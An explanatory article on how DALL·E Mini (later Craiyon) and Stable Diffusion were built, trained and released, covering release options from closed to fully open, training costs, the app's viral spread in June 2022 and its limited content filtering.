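# Craiyon, Stable Diffusion and the decision to release image generators openly

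## Text-to-image models and the ways of releasing them

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Researchers had been building crude ones since about 2015, but the public first took notice in January 2021, when the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced DALL·E. OpenAI did not release that model, and in 2022 Google also withheld two of the strongest models that followed. Two other systems did most to make the technology widely available. DALL·E Mini, which its makers later renamed Craiyon, was a small imitation of DALL·E that anyone could use for free in a web browser. Stable Diffusion, which the London company Stability AI and its partners released in August 2022, went further, because anyone could download the model and run it on a home computer with a good graphics card.

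### What the models learn and what there is to release

A text-to-image model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs captioned pictures through the network in batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch so that the output fits the examples better. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes training DALL·E on 250 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet. After enough captions that mention hedgehogs, the weights link the word to certain shapes and textures, without anyone writing a rule for what a hedgehog looks like. They link "red" and "hat" to other shapes and textures in the same way, so the network can produce a new picture of a hedgehog in a red hat.

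These links are statistical and sometimes fail. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *DALL·E* (2021), uses the example of a hedgehog with a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green trousers. As a caption named more objects, DALL·E more often gave a colour to the wrong one, and rewording a caption could ruin the result even when the meaning stayed the same to a person.

Training a model produces its weights, which are stored in a file. DALL·E's 12 billion weights take up about 24 gigabytes. Stable Diffusion's fit into "a few gigabytes", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Anyone who has the file can run the model, study it, or fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of new pictures) without needing anything more from the developer.

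The code contains the instructions for building, training and running the network, but it cannot generate pictures without the weights, which someone must either obtain or pay to produce through training. The training data are the captioned pictures, or a list of web addresses where they can be found, and access to them lets outsiders check what went into the model. A hosted service releases none of these. The model runs on the operator's machines, and users send prompts and get pictures back.

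News reports often use the word "release" even when a developer has published only part of a text-to-image model and held back the rest. OpenAI's public code repository for DALL-E, its first image generator, contains only the component that compresses pictures into codes and turns the codes back into pictures. It leaves out the much larger component that generates images from text.

OpenAI handled CLIP, a companion model from early 2021, differently, publishing the trained weights but keeping the data. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a piece of text but does not generate pictures. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training it on 400 million pictures with their accompanying text. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model learned by picking out which of 32,768 text snippets belonged to a given picture.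 A model that can do this can also classify photographs without special training for the task. To tell dogs from cats, for example, one checks whether "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" scores higher. On counting tasks, CLIP did only slightly better than guessing.

CLIP became a common part of image generators. For each caption in OpenAI's DALL·E announcement, DALL·E produced 512 candidates and CLIP's scores determined which 32 were shown. Some later generators used CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers. OpenAI published CLIP's weights but never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it, so other groups assembled public substitutes. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how such datasets are filtered, points out that one of these, the LAION collection, still depended on the original CLIP to decide which pictures to keep.

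### Two ways of making a picture

DALL·E is an autoregressive model, so it produces a sequence one item at a time, each depending on those before it. Language models write text this way. To do the same with pictures, Ramesh and colleagues first trained a separate network to divide each image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and replace each patch with one of 8,192 codes, called image tokens. This reduces a small image from nearly 200,000 raw colour values to 1,024 tokens, but loses some detail, such as the texture of a cat's fur or the lettering on a shopfront. The main network then receives the caption and predicts the image tokens one by one, and the first network turns them back into a picture. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, liken the process to machine translation, with image tokens in place of the words of a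 foreign language. Their model, Google's Parti, works this way, as does DALL·E Mini.

A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. In training, the computer adds random noise to a photograph, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to obscure it completely, and the network has to recover the clean image from the noisy one and the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it over many steps. DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all work this way. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes Imagen, which first makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and then uses two more diffusion models to enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. Imagen also relies heavily on guidance. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the caption and another without it, and the program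 exaggerates the difference between them. Increasing guidance brings the picture closer to the prompt, but beyond a point the colours become garish and the scene looks unnatural.

In 2022, neither autoregressive nor diffusion models had a clear lead on the usual statistical measure of how closely a batch of generated pictures resembles real photographs (lower is better). Among autoregressive models, Parti scored 7.23 and the first DALL·E about 18. Among diffusion models, Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL·E 2 scored 10.39. The type of model also did not determine who could use it. Google withheld both Parti and Imagen, while the two systems that reached the public most freely were Craiyon, which is autoregressive, and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model.

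### The range of release options

Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places a developer's release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download and helped distribute Stable Diffusion, but the paper identifies drawbacks at both ends of the scale. Greater openness lets more people audit and study a model and spreads power beyond a few rich companies, but it also makes misuse harder to control.

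At the closed end, the developer keeps the model to itself. Solaiman's examples include Imagen. Outsiders may get a paper and some hand-picked pictures, or may not know that the model exists. The developer can still change or scrap the model, but it can't take back a method it has published. The makers of DALL·E Mini never had DALL·E's weights, but they had OpenAI's papers and its freely available CLIP. *DALL-E Mini Explained*, their report on the Weights & Biases site, describes OpenAI's published research and models as essential to their own work.

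Staged release widens access step by step, leaving time between stages to study how people use the model and decide whether to continue. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, which it released in four sizes over nine months. But a developer cannot take back weights it has already handed out, and the approach fails if the weights leak early. Solaiman cites Stable Diffusion as a warning, writing that its weights leaked 12 days after a first, hosted release. The 12 days may instead be the gap between the two official stages, since the French news site ActuIA dates the release to about 1,000 researchers to 10 August 2022 and the public release to 22 August. The first stage was not purely hosted either, since approved researchers could obtain the weights, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*.

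With hosted access, the public can use the model while the weights stay on the operator's machines. Solaiman distinguishes two levels of hosted access. The first is a simple web page or chat window, as when Midjourney offered its image generator through the chat service Discord. The second is a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests and sometimes allows supervised fine-tuning. Researchers can do more with the second, but the operator has much the same powers in both. It can log prompts, limit the number of pictures per user, quickly tighten a filter, close an account or shut down the service. Meta withdrew the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days of launch, after critics pointed to the risk of disinformation. Outsiders can test a hosted model's outputs but cannot inspect its internals, and they can no longer test it if the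 operator withdraws access. Hosting does not prevent all attacks, since some require only the ability to send queries.

A downloadable model is one whose weights outsiders can copy. They can examine it, build on it, and run it in private for as long as they like, provided they have the hardware. Most people lacked the hardware for large language models, but the public version of Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer could provide. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) contrasted it with DALL·E and wrote, "They released the whole thing". The developer of a downloadable model can publish a better version or sue someone who breaks the licence, but it cannot recall the copies and usually does not know who has them. Users can remove the filters that come with the download, and Stability AI itself described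 its default filter as easy to adjust. Some developers limit downloads to approved applicants, but Solaiman considers this barrier unreliable as a technical control because an approved person can send the file to someone else.

Fully open release adds everything else, above all the training data. Solaiman's examples are language models, including GPT-J from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, which also published the text GPT-J was trained on. Stable Diffusion was close to fully open. Its weights and code were public, and its training pictures came from LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion web addresses of images with their captions. Outsiders can search open data to see what a model was trained on, including material that should never have been there. If the developer later withdraws the list, models already trained on it do not change.

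Even the most restrictive of these options controls only future use. An operator can ban a user to prevent them from generating more images, but it cannot control the images they have already saved.

### January 2021 to August 2022

On 5 January 2021, OpenAI announced DALL·E, which it described as a version of its language model GPT-3 that produced pictures. The announcement showed animals dressed as people, objects that combined unrelated ideas, and signs with legible words. Ramesh and colleagues asked people to compare DALL·E's pictures with those of an earlier system, and in 90% of comparisons a majority of five judges found DALL·E's more realistic. Readers of the announcement could look through samples for captions that OpenAI had prepared, but they could not use the model. The company said it planned to study the effects on jobs, the potential for bias and longer-term ethical questions,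 and gave no date for wider access.

| Date | System | Developer | Family | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | DALL·E | OpenAI | Autoregressive | Sample pictures only |
| July 2021 | DALL·E Mini | Small team at a Hugging Face and Google Cloud community event | Autoregressive | Free web demo, code and weights |
| April 2022 | DALL·E 2 | OpenAI | Diffusion | Hosted access for a few trusted users |
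| May 2022 | Imagen | Google | Diffusion | Paper and sample pictures |
| June 2022 | DALL·E Mini's viral month | As above | Autoregressive | The free web demo, now with a mass audience |
| June 2022 | Parti | Google | Autoregressive | Paper, sample pictures and a set of test prompts |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and partners | Diffusion | Weights and code, first for researchers, then for everyone |

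Besides DALL·E Mini, the public tools of 2021 included DALLE-pytorch, an open-source reconstruction of DALL·E available to hobbyists, and ruDALL-E, a similar Russian-language model from the Russian bank Sber. Artists favoured VQGAN+CLIP, which started from a random or chosen image and repeatedly altered it to raise CLIP's score for how well it matched the prompt. The method was slow, and its pictures tended to look dreamlike.

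DALL·E 2's release was both staged and hosted, as OpenAI widened access in steps but kept the weights throughout. OpenAI announced the model on 6 April 2022 (Kahn, *Move over, Photoshop*, 2022) and let in a limited number of trusted users. By 18 May they had made over 3 million images, and the company was preparing to add up to 1,000 people a week (OpenAI, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). In July it began inviting a million people from the waiting list (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). In September it dropped the list, and by then more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). OpenAI credited better safety systems for this last step. Competition may also have played a part, though OpenAI's post does not mention it, because a month earlier Stable Diffusion had become available to anyone with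 a suitable graphics card, with no approval needed.

Google's papers on Imagen and Parti list bias in the training data and possible misuse among the reasons for not releasing the models. Three months after the first paper, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model of the same general kind, for anyone to copy. Nobody can undo that decision, so the remaining question is what people gained and lost when these models became freely available.

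## How DALL·E Mini was built and trained

Eight people built DALL·E Mini in July 2021, during a community week that Hugging Face and Google Cloud ran for programmers. They had only a few days on borrowed hardware, so they assembled much of the system from networks that other groups had trained and published. In spring 2022, training began on a much larger version, DALL·E Mega, which helped make the app suddenly popular that June.

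### From a caption to a picture

DALL·E Mini combines three networks. A VQGAN turns pictures into image tokens and back. BART, a network designed for text, predicts the image tokens from a caption. CLIP then ranks the finished pictures.

VQGAN is short for vector-quantised generative adversarial network, a design that Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer published in 2020. Its encoder halves the width and height of a picture four times, so a square of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The encoder describes each cell with a short list of numbers, finds the closest match in a codebook of 16,384 such lists, and keeps only the match's position in the codebook, which is the image token. The decoder looks up the 256 tokens in the codebook and draws a picture from them.

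The encoder and decoder train together to produce an output picture that resembles the input. Comparing the two pixel by pixel tends to give blurry results, so VQGAN training also uses a perceptual loss, which compares the shapes and textures that another trained network detects in each picture. A further network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish reconstructions from real pictures, while the VQGAN learns to produce reconstructions that the discriminator classifies as real. As a result, the decoder can draw convincing fur or foliage even though the tokens do not record every hair or leaf.

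BART has an encoder and a decoder of its own. In ordinary use, the encoder takes in a text and the decoder writes another text, such as a summary. The DALL·E Mini team needed only a few changes to make it draw. They gave the decoder a separate vocabulary of image tokens in place of words, and they fixed the length of its output at 256 tokens. To make a picture, the system then works as follows, according to the team's Weights & Biases report:

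1. BART's encoder converts the caption into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context.
2. BART's decoder receives these numbers and a marker for the start of the sequence. It gives each of the 16,384 codes a score, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The program draws one code at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the sequence. The decoder runs again with the longer sequence, and this repeats until there are 256 tokens.
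4. The VQGAN's decoder turns the tokens into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.
5. After the program has made 128 pictures in this way, CLIP scores them all against the caption and the program keeps the best eight.

The random draws in step 3 let one caption give 128 different pictures. They also make the quality uneven, because the decoder cannot change a token once the program has drawn it, and an unlucky early choice affects everything after it. CLIP's ranking removes many of the failures without further training, but it also makes the samples look better than the model's typical output. OpenAI had chosen the samples for its DALL·E announcement the same way, also keeping one in sixteen.

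This method is still in use. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes an open-weight image model from Nvidia that also generates images token by token, with a codebook twelve times as large as DALL·E Mini's.

### How far the tokens compress a picture

An uncompressed colour picture needs three bytes per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 bytes. The VQGAN replaces the picture with 256 tokens. Each token has 16,384 possible values, which is 2 to the power of 14, so it takes 14 bits, and all 256 tokens take 448 bytes. The tokens are therefore about 439 times smaller than the raw picture.

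DALL·E compressed its pictures less than DALL·E Mini does. It used 1,024 tokens of 13 bits each, or 1,664 bytes per picture, nearly four times as much as DALL·E Mini. Each DALL·E token represented a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, while each DALL·E Mini token represents 16 by 16. A small face in a crowd might fit inside one of these larger patches, in which case one of 16,384 codes has to represent all of its features.

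Training on the coarser grid took far less computation. BART is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and a standard transformer predicts each token using every token before it. With a quarter as many tokens, it has only about a sixteenth as many pairs of tokens to process. Working directly with pixels would have been infeasible on the team's hardware because the sequence would have been hundreds of times longer.

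### What the training adjusts

The VQGAN was ready before the main training began, so the team ran every picture through it once and stored the tokens. BART's task was then to predict the stored tokens from the caption. At each of the 256 positions, the decoder receives the caption and the correct tokens up to that point, and gives a probability for every possible next token. The training loss depends only on the probability that it gave to the correct one:

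L = −(1/256) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₂₅₆)

Here p₁ is the probability the decoder gives the correct token at the first position, p₂ at the second, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. This is the cross-entropy loss, which language models also use. A correct token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum inside the average, and one given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.61. A decoder that guessed blindly would give every possible token a probability of 1/16,384, for a loss of ln 16,384, or about 9.70 per token.

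Training lowers the loss from there, but not to zero, because a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many different pictures. A loss of 5, for example, would mean that the decoder's uncertainty was equivalent, on average, to a choice among about 148 equally likely codes.

The loss also doesn't measure how a picture looks. If the correct token stands for one shade of grass, the formula penalises the decoder as much for predicting a slightly different shade as for predicting a patch of brick. A lower loss usually goes with better pictures, but someone still has to look at the pictures to judge their quality.

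### Data, hardware and cost

*DALL·E Mini Model Card* (Dayma, Patil and colleagues, 2021) lists three public collections of captioned pictures as the training data. Conceptual Captions has 3 million picture-caption pairs and Conceptual 12M has 12 million. The third is OpenAI's selection of about 15 million pictures from YFCC100M, a collection of photographs from the website Flickr. The team had storage for only 2 million of these, and captioned each one by joining its title and description.

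BART trained on about 15 million pairs, roughly a seventeenth as many as DALL·E. It had about 0.4 billion weights, 27 times fewer than DALL·E. Training took three days on one TPU v3-8, a unit with eight of Google's processors for machine learning. Each processor handled 56 pictures at a time, and the program added up the results of eight rounds before changing the weights, so each update drew on 56 × 8 × 8 = 3,584 pictures. The loss was still falling when training stopped, but the community week was ending and the team was about to lose access to the TPU.

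The team estimated the cost of this training at less than $200. Google rents out spare units cheaply but can take them back at any time. The price was then $2.40 an hour, or about $173 for 72 hours. The team could accept interruptions because its program saved the model every hour. Trial runs and the search for good settings would have added about $1,000. The team paid none of this because Google provided the computing for free.

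Both figures leave out most of what it took to make the system. The team started from a VQGAN that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and from a BART encoder that already worked on English text. CLIP alone had required many times more training pictures than the team used. In 2021 a small group could cheaply connect published networks into an image generator, but the same group could not have produced all the parts for $200. OpenAI had to train all of DALL·E's components from scratch.

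The team also handled captions differently from OpenAI. DALL·E processes the caption and picture as a single sequence, from left to right. BART's encoder processes the whole caption at once, so its representation of each word can depend on the words both before and after it. In "a bat hanging in a cave", the later words help show that the bat is an animal. Using separate components for text and pictures also allowed each to have its own vocabulary.

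### What the first model could and could not draw

The developers thought DALL·E's pictures were still much better than theirs. They compared DALL·E Mini with DALLE-pytorch, the best open imitation they knew of, by generating 128 pictures per prompt with each model and using CLIP to select eight. Both did well on landscapes, and the developers found DALL·E Mini's pictures more relevant, more detailed and slightly better overall. They relied on their own impressions, whereas OpenAI had used independent judges to evaluate DALL·E.

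DALL·E Mini's developers acknowledged that it drew people and faces badly and that its animals usually looked unrealistic. The model understood only English, and it was hard to predict which prompts would work. It drew "a logo of an armchair in the shape of an avocado" well, which pleased the team because OpenAI had used an avocado armchair to show off DALL·E. But it produced nothing relevant for "a logo of a computer", so users had to ask for "an illustration of a computer" instead. The developers advised writing prompts that resembled the captions in the training data. They also saw social bias in its pictures of people, though the poor image quality made this hard to study.

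Some prompting tricks that worked on other systems had no effect on DALL·E Mini. Users of other generators had found that adding "Unreal Engine", the name of a video game engine, to a prompt gave more polished pictures. This made no difference to DALL·E Mini's pictures, perhaps because few or none of its training captions mentioned the engine. Repeating the description several times in one prompt, as OpenAI often did with DALL·E, did not help either.

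DALL·E Mini drew faces poorly because of its VQGAN. The ready-made version had been trained on ImageNet, which contains relatively few pictures of people, so it was poor at turning faces into tokens and back. The team trained it further on 2 million pictures for about 20 hours, using two professional graphics cards, but faces hardly improved. They suspected mode collapse, a common fault in networks trained against a discriminator, in which the network produces only a narrow range of outputs. A better BART could not have solved the problem, because the VQGAN's decoder draws every picture. The team proposed training a new VQGAN from scratch.

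### DALL·E Mega

DALL·E Mega kept DALL·E Mini's basic design but used a much larger version of BART. The project's training journal, *DALL·E Mega*, describes 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, with each token represented by 2,048 numbers. The weights file in DALLE mini's *dalle-mega* repository on Hugging Face is 10.4 gigabytes, or about 2.6 billion weights at the usual four bytes each. Adding up the layers in the journal gives nearly the same total. Mega was thus about six times the size of DALL·E Mini but less than a quarter of the size of DALL·E.

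| | DALL·E | DALL·E Mini | DALL·E Mega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 12 billion | About 0.4 billion | About 2.6 billion |
| Training pairs | 250 million | About 15 million | Not documented |
| Image tokens per picture | 1,024 | 256 | 256 |
| Codes to choose from | 8,192 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Longest caption, in text tokens | 256 | 1,024 | 64 |
| Treatment of the caption | One sequence with the picture | Separate encoder | Separate encoder |

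Mega accepted much shorter captions than DALL·E Mini, but its limit of 64 text tokens (words or parts of words) still allowed a few sentences. The project offered the same VQGAN for use with both models, so Mega probably had some of the same trouble with faces.

The larger network needed a different optimizer, which is the rule that turns the errors on a batch of pictures into changes to the weights. The team had trained DALL·E Mini with Adafactor, but training became unstable as the model grew. *Evaluation of Distributed Shampoo* compares Adafactor with two alternatives, Adam and Distributed Shampoo, on a model with 200 million weights. The team tried a range of learning rates for each optimizer, since a good optimizer can perform badly if its steps are too large or too small.

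The team chose an optimizer called Distributed Shampoo. Adam, another optimizer, sets the size of each weight's step from the recent corrections to that weight. Distributed Shampoo also tracks how the corrections to different weights in a layer vary together. This can lead to a good solution in fewer steps, but each step takes more memory and arithmetic. For Mega, the team spread the extra memory over many processors and updated the part of the calculation that took the most computing once every ten steps.

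Training ran on 256 TPU processors, 32 times as many as DALL·E Mini had used. Each copy of the model occupied eight processors, so 32 copies worked in parallel, and each update at first drew on 4,224 pictures. During training, the team lowered the learning rate when progress stalled. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to keep it from relying too much on any one of them, but abandoned it when it did not seem to help. After 800 million training samples they switched to more precise arithmetic, which slowed training by only a fifth.

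They also changed the test pictures after about 500 million samples, because they worried that the old ones differed too much from the training data. The loss in the published curves rises at that point only because the test changed. The many changes during the run also make it hard to tell how much each one helped.

By 28 June 2022, Mega had been training for 56 days, and the people who made the app popular that month were using an unfinished model. Mega had by then used about 600 times as many processor-hours as DALL·E Mini, which would have cost about $100,000 at the price the team quoted in 2021. Google's research programme again provided the computing. The $200 figure applies only to the small model of 2021.

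### Super conditioning

The team also used a technique they called super conditioning to make pictures follow the caption more closely. It adapts guidance, which Imagen and other diffusion models use, to a model that produces one token at a time. The team credits the idea to the programmer Katherine Crowson, who had tried it on a small image model.

Boris Dayma, the project's lead developer, explained the method in a thread on Twitter, posting as borisdayma (2022). During training, the program leaves out the caption 10 to 20% of the time, so the network also learns to predict pictures without one. During generation, the decoder scores every code twice for each token, once with the caption and once without it. The program then combines the scores:

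score = score without caption + s × (score with caption − score without caption)

The number s is the conditioning scale. When s is 0, the caption has no effect, and when s is 1, the formula gives the ordinary score with the caption. Values above 1 amplify the difference the caption makes.

Suppose the prompt asks for a red barn and only two codes are plausible for the next patch, one for red boards and one for grey. Without the caption, red scores 0.5 and grey scores 1.0, which gives red a probability of 38%. With the caption, both score 1.0, so red rises to 50%. At a scale of 4, the score for red becomes 0.5 + 4 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 2.5 while grey stays at 1.0, which raises the probability of red to 82%.

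Super conditioning helps because many captions on the internet describe their pictures badly, so a network trained on them learns that a caption is only a loose guide to its picture. The method makes pictures follow their captions more closely than the training examples did. But it also makes the pictures for a given prompt more alike, and each one takes more computing because of the second set of scores. Dayma noted that the model sometimes did well without the method but more often missed details from the prompt.

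The project's code, which a user copied to Hugging Face under the heading *Upload 46 files*, follows this description. Its generation function accepts a conditioning scale, which is 1 by default. For any other value, the caller must also supply a second prompt for the scores without the caption. The documentation of *min dalle*, an independent version of the model, gives the formula in an equivalent form, as s × the score with the caption + (1 − s) × the score without it. *min dalle* uses an empty prompt for the scores without the caption, and its examples use scales of 4 and 16.

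### Gaps in the documentation

The size of the training set is uncertain even for DALL·E Mini. The three collections add up to 17 million pairs, yet the developers reported using about 15 million. Some of the pictures may no longer have been online, since the two Conceptual collections are lists of web addresses. The developers also contradict themselves in their report, writing in one place that they used all the pictures they had and in another that they did not.

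Much less information is available about Mega's training data. The training journal does not name the data. *DALL-E Mega Model Card*, a summary of the project's reports by the user puffy310, mentions improvements to the dataset that involved CLIP scores but does not describe them. Another user opened a discussion titled "Dataset details" on DALLE mini's *dalle-mega* page, and it was still open more than two years later.

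*Text-to-Image Goes Viral*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the training set higher, at 30 million pairs. This may be because Mega used all 15 million of the Flickr photographs in OpenAI's selection, since these and the two Conceptual collections add up to exactly 30 million. But the team's optimizer tests suggest an even larger set. In those tests the model trained on 60.8 million pictures (50,000 steps of 1,216 each), which the team described as less than one pass through the data. If that is right, the project had more than 60 million pairs by early 2022.

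The difference affects how often each picture was used in training. Mega's training went through at least 1.8 billion samples, which means about 120 passes through 15 million pictures but no more than 30 through 60 million. Outsiders also cannot be sure what the data left out, because DeepLearning.AI reported that the public datasets had been filtered for sexual and violent pictures, whereas Dayma and colleagues described the training data as unfiltered. Both could be true if the people who compiled the datasets did some filtering and the DALL·E Mini team did none.

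Estimates of Mega's carbon emissions differ by a factor of 40. The model card's page information on Hugging Face, which Ezi edited in *Model Card & Inference deactivation*, gives 450,300 grams, or about 450 kilograms. The card's text gave 4,503 kilograms, ten times as much, probably because someone misplaced a decimal point. Alan2021Cam later corrected the text's figure to 18,013 kilograms in *Update The Estimated Carbon Emission for DALL-E Mega*, and the project accepted the change.

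The last increase, by a factor of four, probably corrects a mistake in counting the hardware. Each of the 32 TPU units contains four chips, and the lower figure is consistent with counting each unit as one chip. *DALL·E Mini Model Card* has the same discrepancy. Its text gives 30.16 kilograms, while its page information gives exactly a quarter of that. The higher figures for the two models also agree after adjusting for computing time, so 18,000 kilograms is the most credible estimate for Mega. That estimate covers only the first 56 days of training, so the total must be higher.

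## How DALL·E Mini spread and became Craiyon

DALL·E Mini was open to the public for almost a year before most people heard of it. The team put a free demo online for the community event of July 2021, won first place, and kept the demo running. In early June 2022, its pictures suddenly spread across Twitter and Reddit. By the end of that month, the app had a new name, Craiyon, and its own website.

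### From event demo to public service

Boris Dayma had wanted to copy DALL·E since OpenAI announced it in January 2021. He told Rao, in *How the author of DALL-E Mini created the ultimate meme maker*, that he promised on Twitter to build his own version and then did nothing for six months. He then joined an event that gave him teammates, fast processors and engineers to ask for help. After a day or two of training, the model drew dark images for a beach at night and bright ones for a beach by day, but neither was recognisable as a beach. Some days later it could draw a snowy mountain.

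The demo ran as a Space, Hugging Face's term for a small app that anyone can open in a browser. Many Spaces do their computing on Hugging Face's machines, but this one forwarded each prompt to TPUs that Google kept lending the team after the event, according to Weights & Biases' *The Infrastructure Behind Serving DALL·E Mini*, an account by one of the developers. A small, cheap server distributed the prompts, so the team could add or remove TPUs without taking the app down. Google lent the TPUs for free, but the team paid for everything else.

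Traffic to the DALL·E Mini demo rose sharply when OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, and again when Google published its Imagen paper in May. Few people could use either model, and some who read about them evidently looked for one they could use. Traffic spiked again when Vinesauce, a group of video game streamers, tried the demo.

At some point that spring the team replaced the small 2021 model in the app with the much larger DALL·E Mega, which was still in training, and kept loading newer weights as they became ready. The app improved because of these updates. Dayma said in The New Daily's *Dall-E mini* (2022) that the improvement was slight from one day to the next but obvious over a week. Mega learned from captioned pictures, not from its users' requests as The New Daily inferred.

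### The surge of June 2022

The Daily Dot, citing the internet-culture site Know Your Meme, traces the craze to a 4 June Twitter thread of nightmarish pictures of Queen Elizabeth. Users of the forum 4chan were soon making pictures of the actor Warwick Davis in one scene after another. On 8 June someone opened a Reddit forum for odd DALL·E Mini pictures, and it gained over 10,000 followers in two days. A similar Twitter account, Weird Dall-E Generations, had more than 890,000 followers when TIME published *Fun AI Apps Are Everywhere Right Now* later that month. TIME also reported Dayma's estimate that over 200,000 people were using the app every day.

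In many of the jokes, users put a famous person or character in an unlikely place and named the kind of camera that had supposedly caught them. One of the most popular prompts was for CCTV footage of Jesus Christ stealing a bike. Dayma had not foreseen any of this. His most adventurous test prompt had been the Eiffel Tower on the moon. He told Rao that the app probably took off once the model could handle more complex scenes and draw famous people recognisably.

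*DALL·E Mini Won*, a July 2022 commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge, gives more weight to access. OpenAI had let about 50,000 people use DALL·E 2 by 1 July. Dayma's app had about four times that many users on a single day in June. The commentary also credits the app's borrowed name and the clumsiness of its pictures, which made them funnier than DALL·E 2's polished ones.

On a Saturday evening, probably 4 June, the server queues reached their limit of 100 waiting requests, which was meant to keep the wait to about two minutes, and the system began turning people away. The team brought in smaller TPUs, but these had too little memory for the app as it then ran. To make Mega fit, the developers split its weights across the eight processors in each unit instead of keeping a full copy on every processor. They also stored most of the numbers at half precision. They kept the VQGAN, which draws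 the finished picture, at full precision because it otherwise sometimes produced plain black images.

Heavy traffic also affected the quality of the pictures. In one version of the system, a TPU unit made 64 pictures at a time. When only one person was waiting, all 64 were for that person's prompt, and CLIP picked the best nine to show. When four people were waiting, each prompt got 16 pictures, so CLIP could discard only seven. In their 2021 tests, the developers had kept eight pictures out of 128. Many people who tried the app at its busiest therefore saw results closer to the model's typical output, including its failures.

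Around 7 June the developers noticed that traffic had levelled off suspiciously at about 1,200 requests a minute. The server that shared out the prompts had reached a default limit on open files, and every network connection counted as one. Once they raised the limit, traffic jumped and then settled near 2,000 requests a minute. On 10 June a user complained in a discussion on the demo's page, *Too much traffic* (Tigs, 2022), that the app still could not cope. In BBC Science Focus' *Dall-E mini*, Dayma said that each time he made the app more efficient, more people arrived.

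The most commonly repeated figure for the app's output, 50,000 images a day, is almost certainly far too low for this period. The Decoder's *DALL-E mini becomes Craiyon and hopefully the confusion stops now* credits it to Hugging Face, and *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* credits it to Wired. At nine images per prompt, 50,000 a day is about four prompts a minute, but the developers' logs show 2,000 requests a minute. If each request was a prompt and the rate held all day, the app would have returned about 26 million images, minus those for failed requests. The Algorithmic Bridge gives a peak of 50 million a day, exactly a thousand times the usual figure, so someone may have confused thousands with millions. However, 50 million would have needed nearly double the traffic in the logs.

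### The change of name

OpenAI asked for DALL·E Mini to be renamed to avoid confusion with its own model, according to an explanation on Craiyon's site that Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Rebranding As Craiyon* reported on 20 June 2022. The Algorithmic Bridge found that many people on Twitter and Reddit thought the two systems were the same, although they had little in common technically.

Dayma defended the old name in an interview with Al-Sibai, in *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI*. He said researchers often name a model after the one that inspired it, as with ALBERT and CamemBERT, which are named after the language model BERT. He estimated that about 300 projects used the name DALL·E and that his was just the most famous. He denied that OpenAI had been angry, but he doubted that asking for a new name had been the best approach.

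The new site also gave the project a way to earn money. Dayma told BBC Science Focus that he wanted the generator to stay free for everyone and to pay for itself. The Decoder reported that he planned to sell advertising and premium services. Visitors could use their pictures privately at no charge but were to contact him about commercial use. Although Craiyon was now a commercial hosted service, the Mega weights that powered it in June remained free to download.

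### What the app did to prevent harmful pictures

The developer of an image generator can try to prevent harmful pictures by removing such material from the training data, refusing certain prompts, or running an output filter, a separate classifier that checks each finished picture and blocks some. Accounts of DALL·E Mini conflict, partly because they concern different methods.

The sources differ most about the training data. A warning on the app and the model card by Dayma and colleagues both described the data as unfiltered. The New Daily attributes the phrase "unfiltered data from the internet" to Dayma himself, along with a figure of 400 to 500 million items, far more than in the datasets the project documented. But TIME reported in the same month that Dayma said he had filtered out the worst content, which agrees with *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*.

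Dayma's answer to Al-Sibai helps explain the difference. He said that some earlier models by other people had produced sexual images from innocent prompts, and that he had tried to stop his from doing so. He thought the effort was working well. That aim is narrower than stopping users who ask for sexual images. The word "unfiltered" may also have been accurate for the 2021 model but out of date for Mega, since the card gives one description of the data for an app that incorporated both.

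BBC Science Focus reported that the app would accept any prompt, including requests for racist or extremely violent scenes. Al-Sibai's colleagues at Futurism used it to make pictures of Richard Nixon snorting cocaine in the Oval Office. The app may still have blocked a few words, but it let a great deal through.

The generator also seems to have had no output filter. The developers' description of their servers in early June mentions only the generator's three networks, none of which screened pictures for safety. The Decoder wrote that Craiyon had no safeguards like those OpenAI was exploring and that it produced explicit images of celebrities or children. The article does not make clear whether "explicit" means sexual or violent, and its examples include babies with guns.

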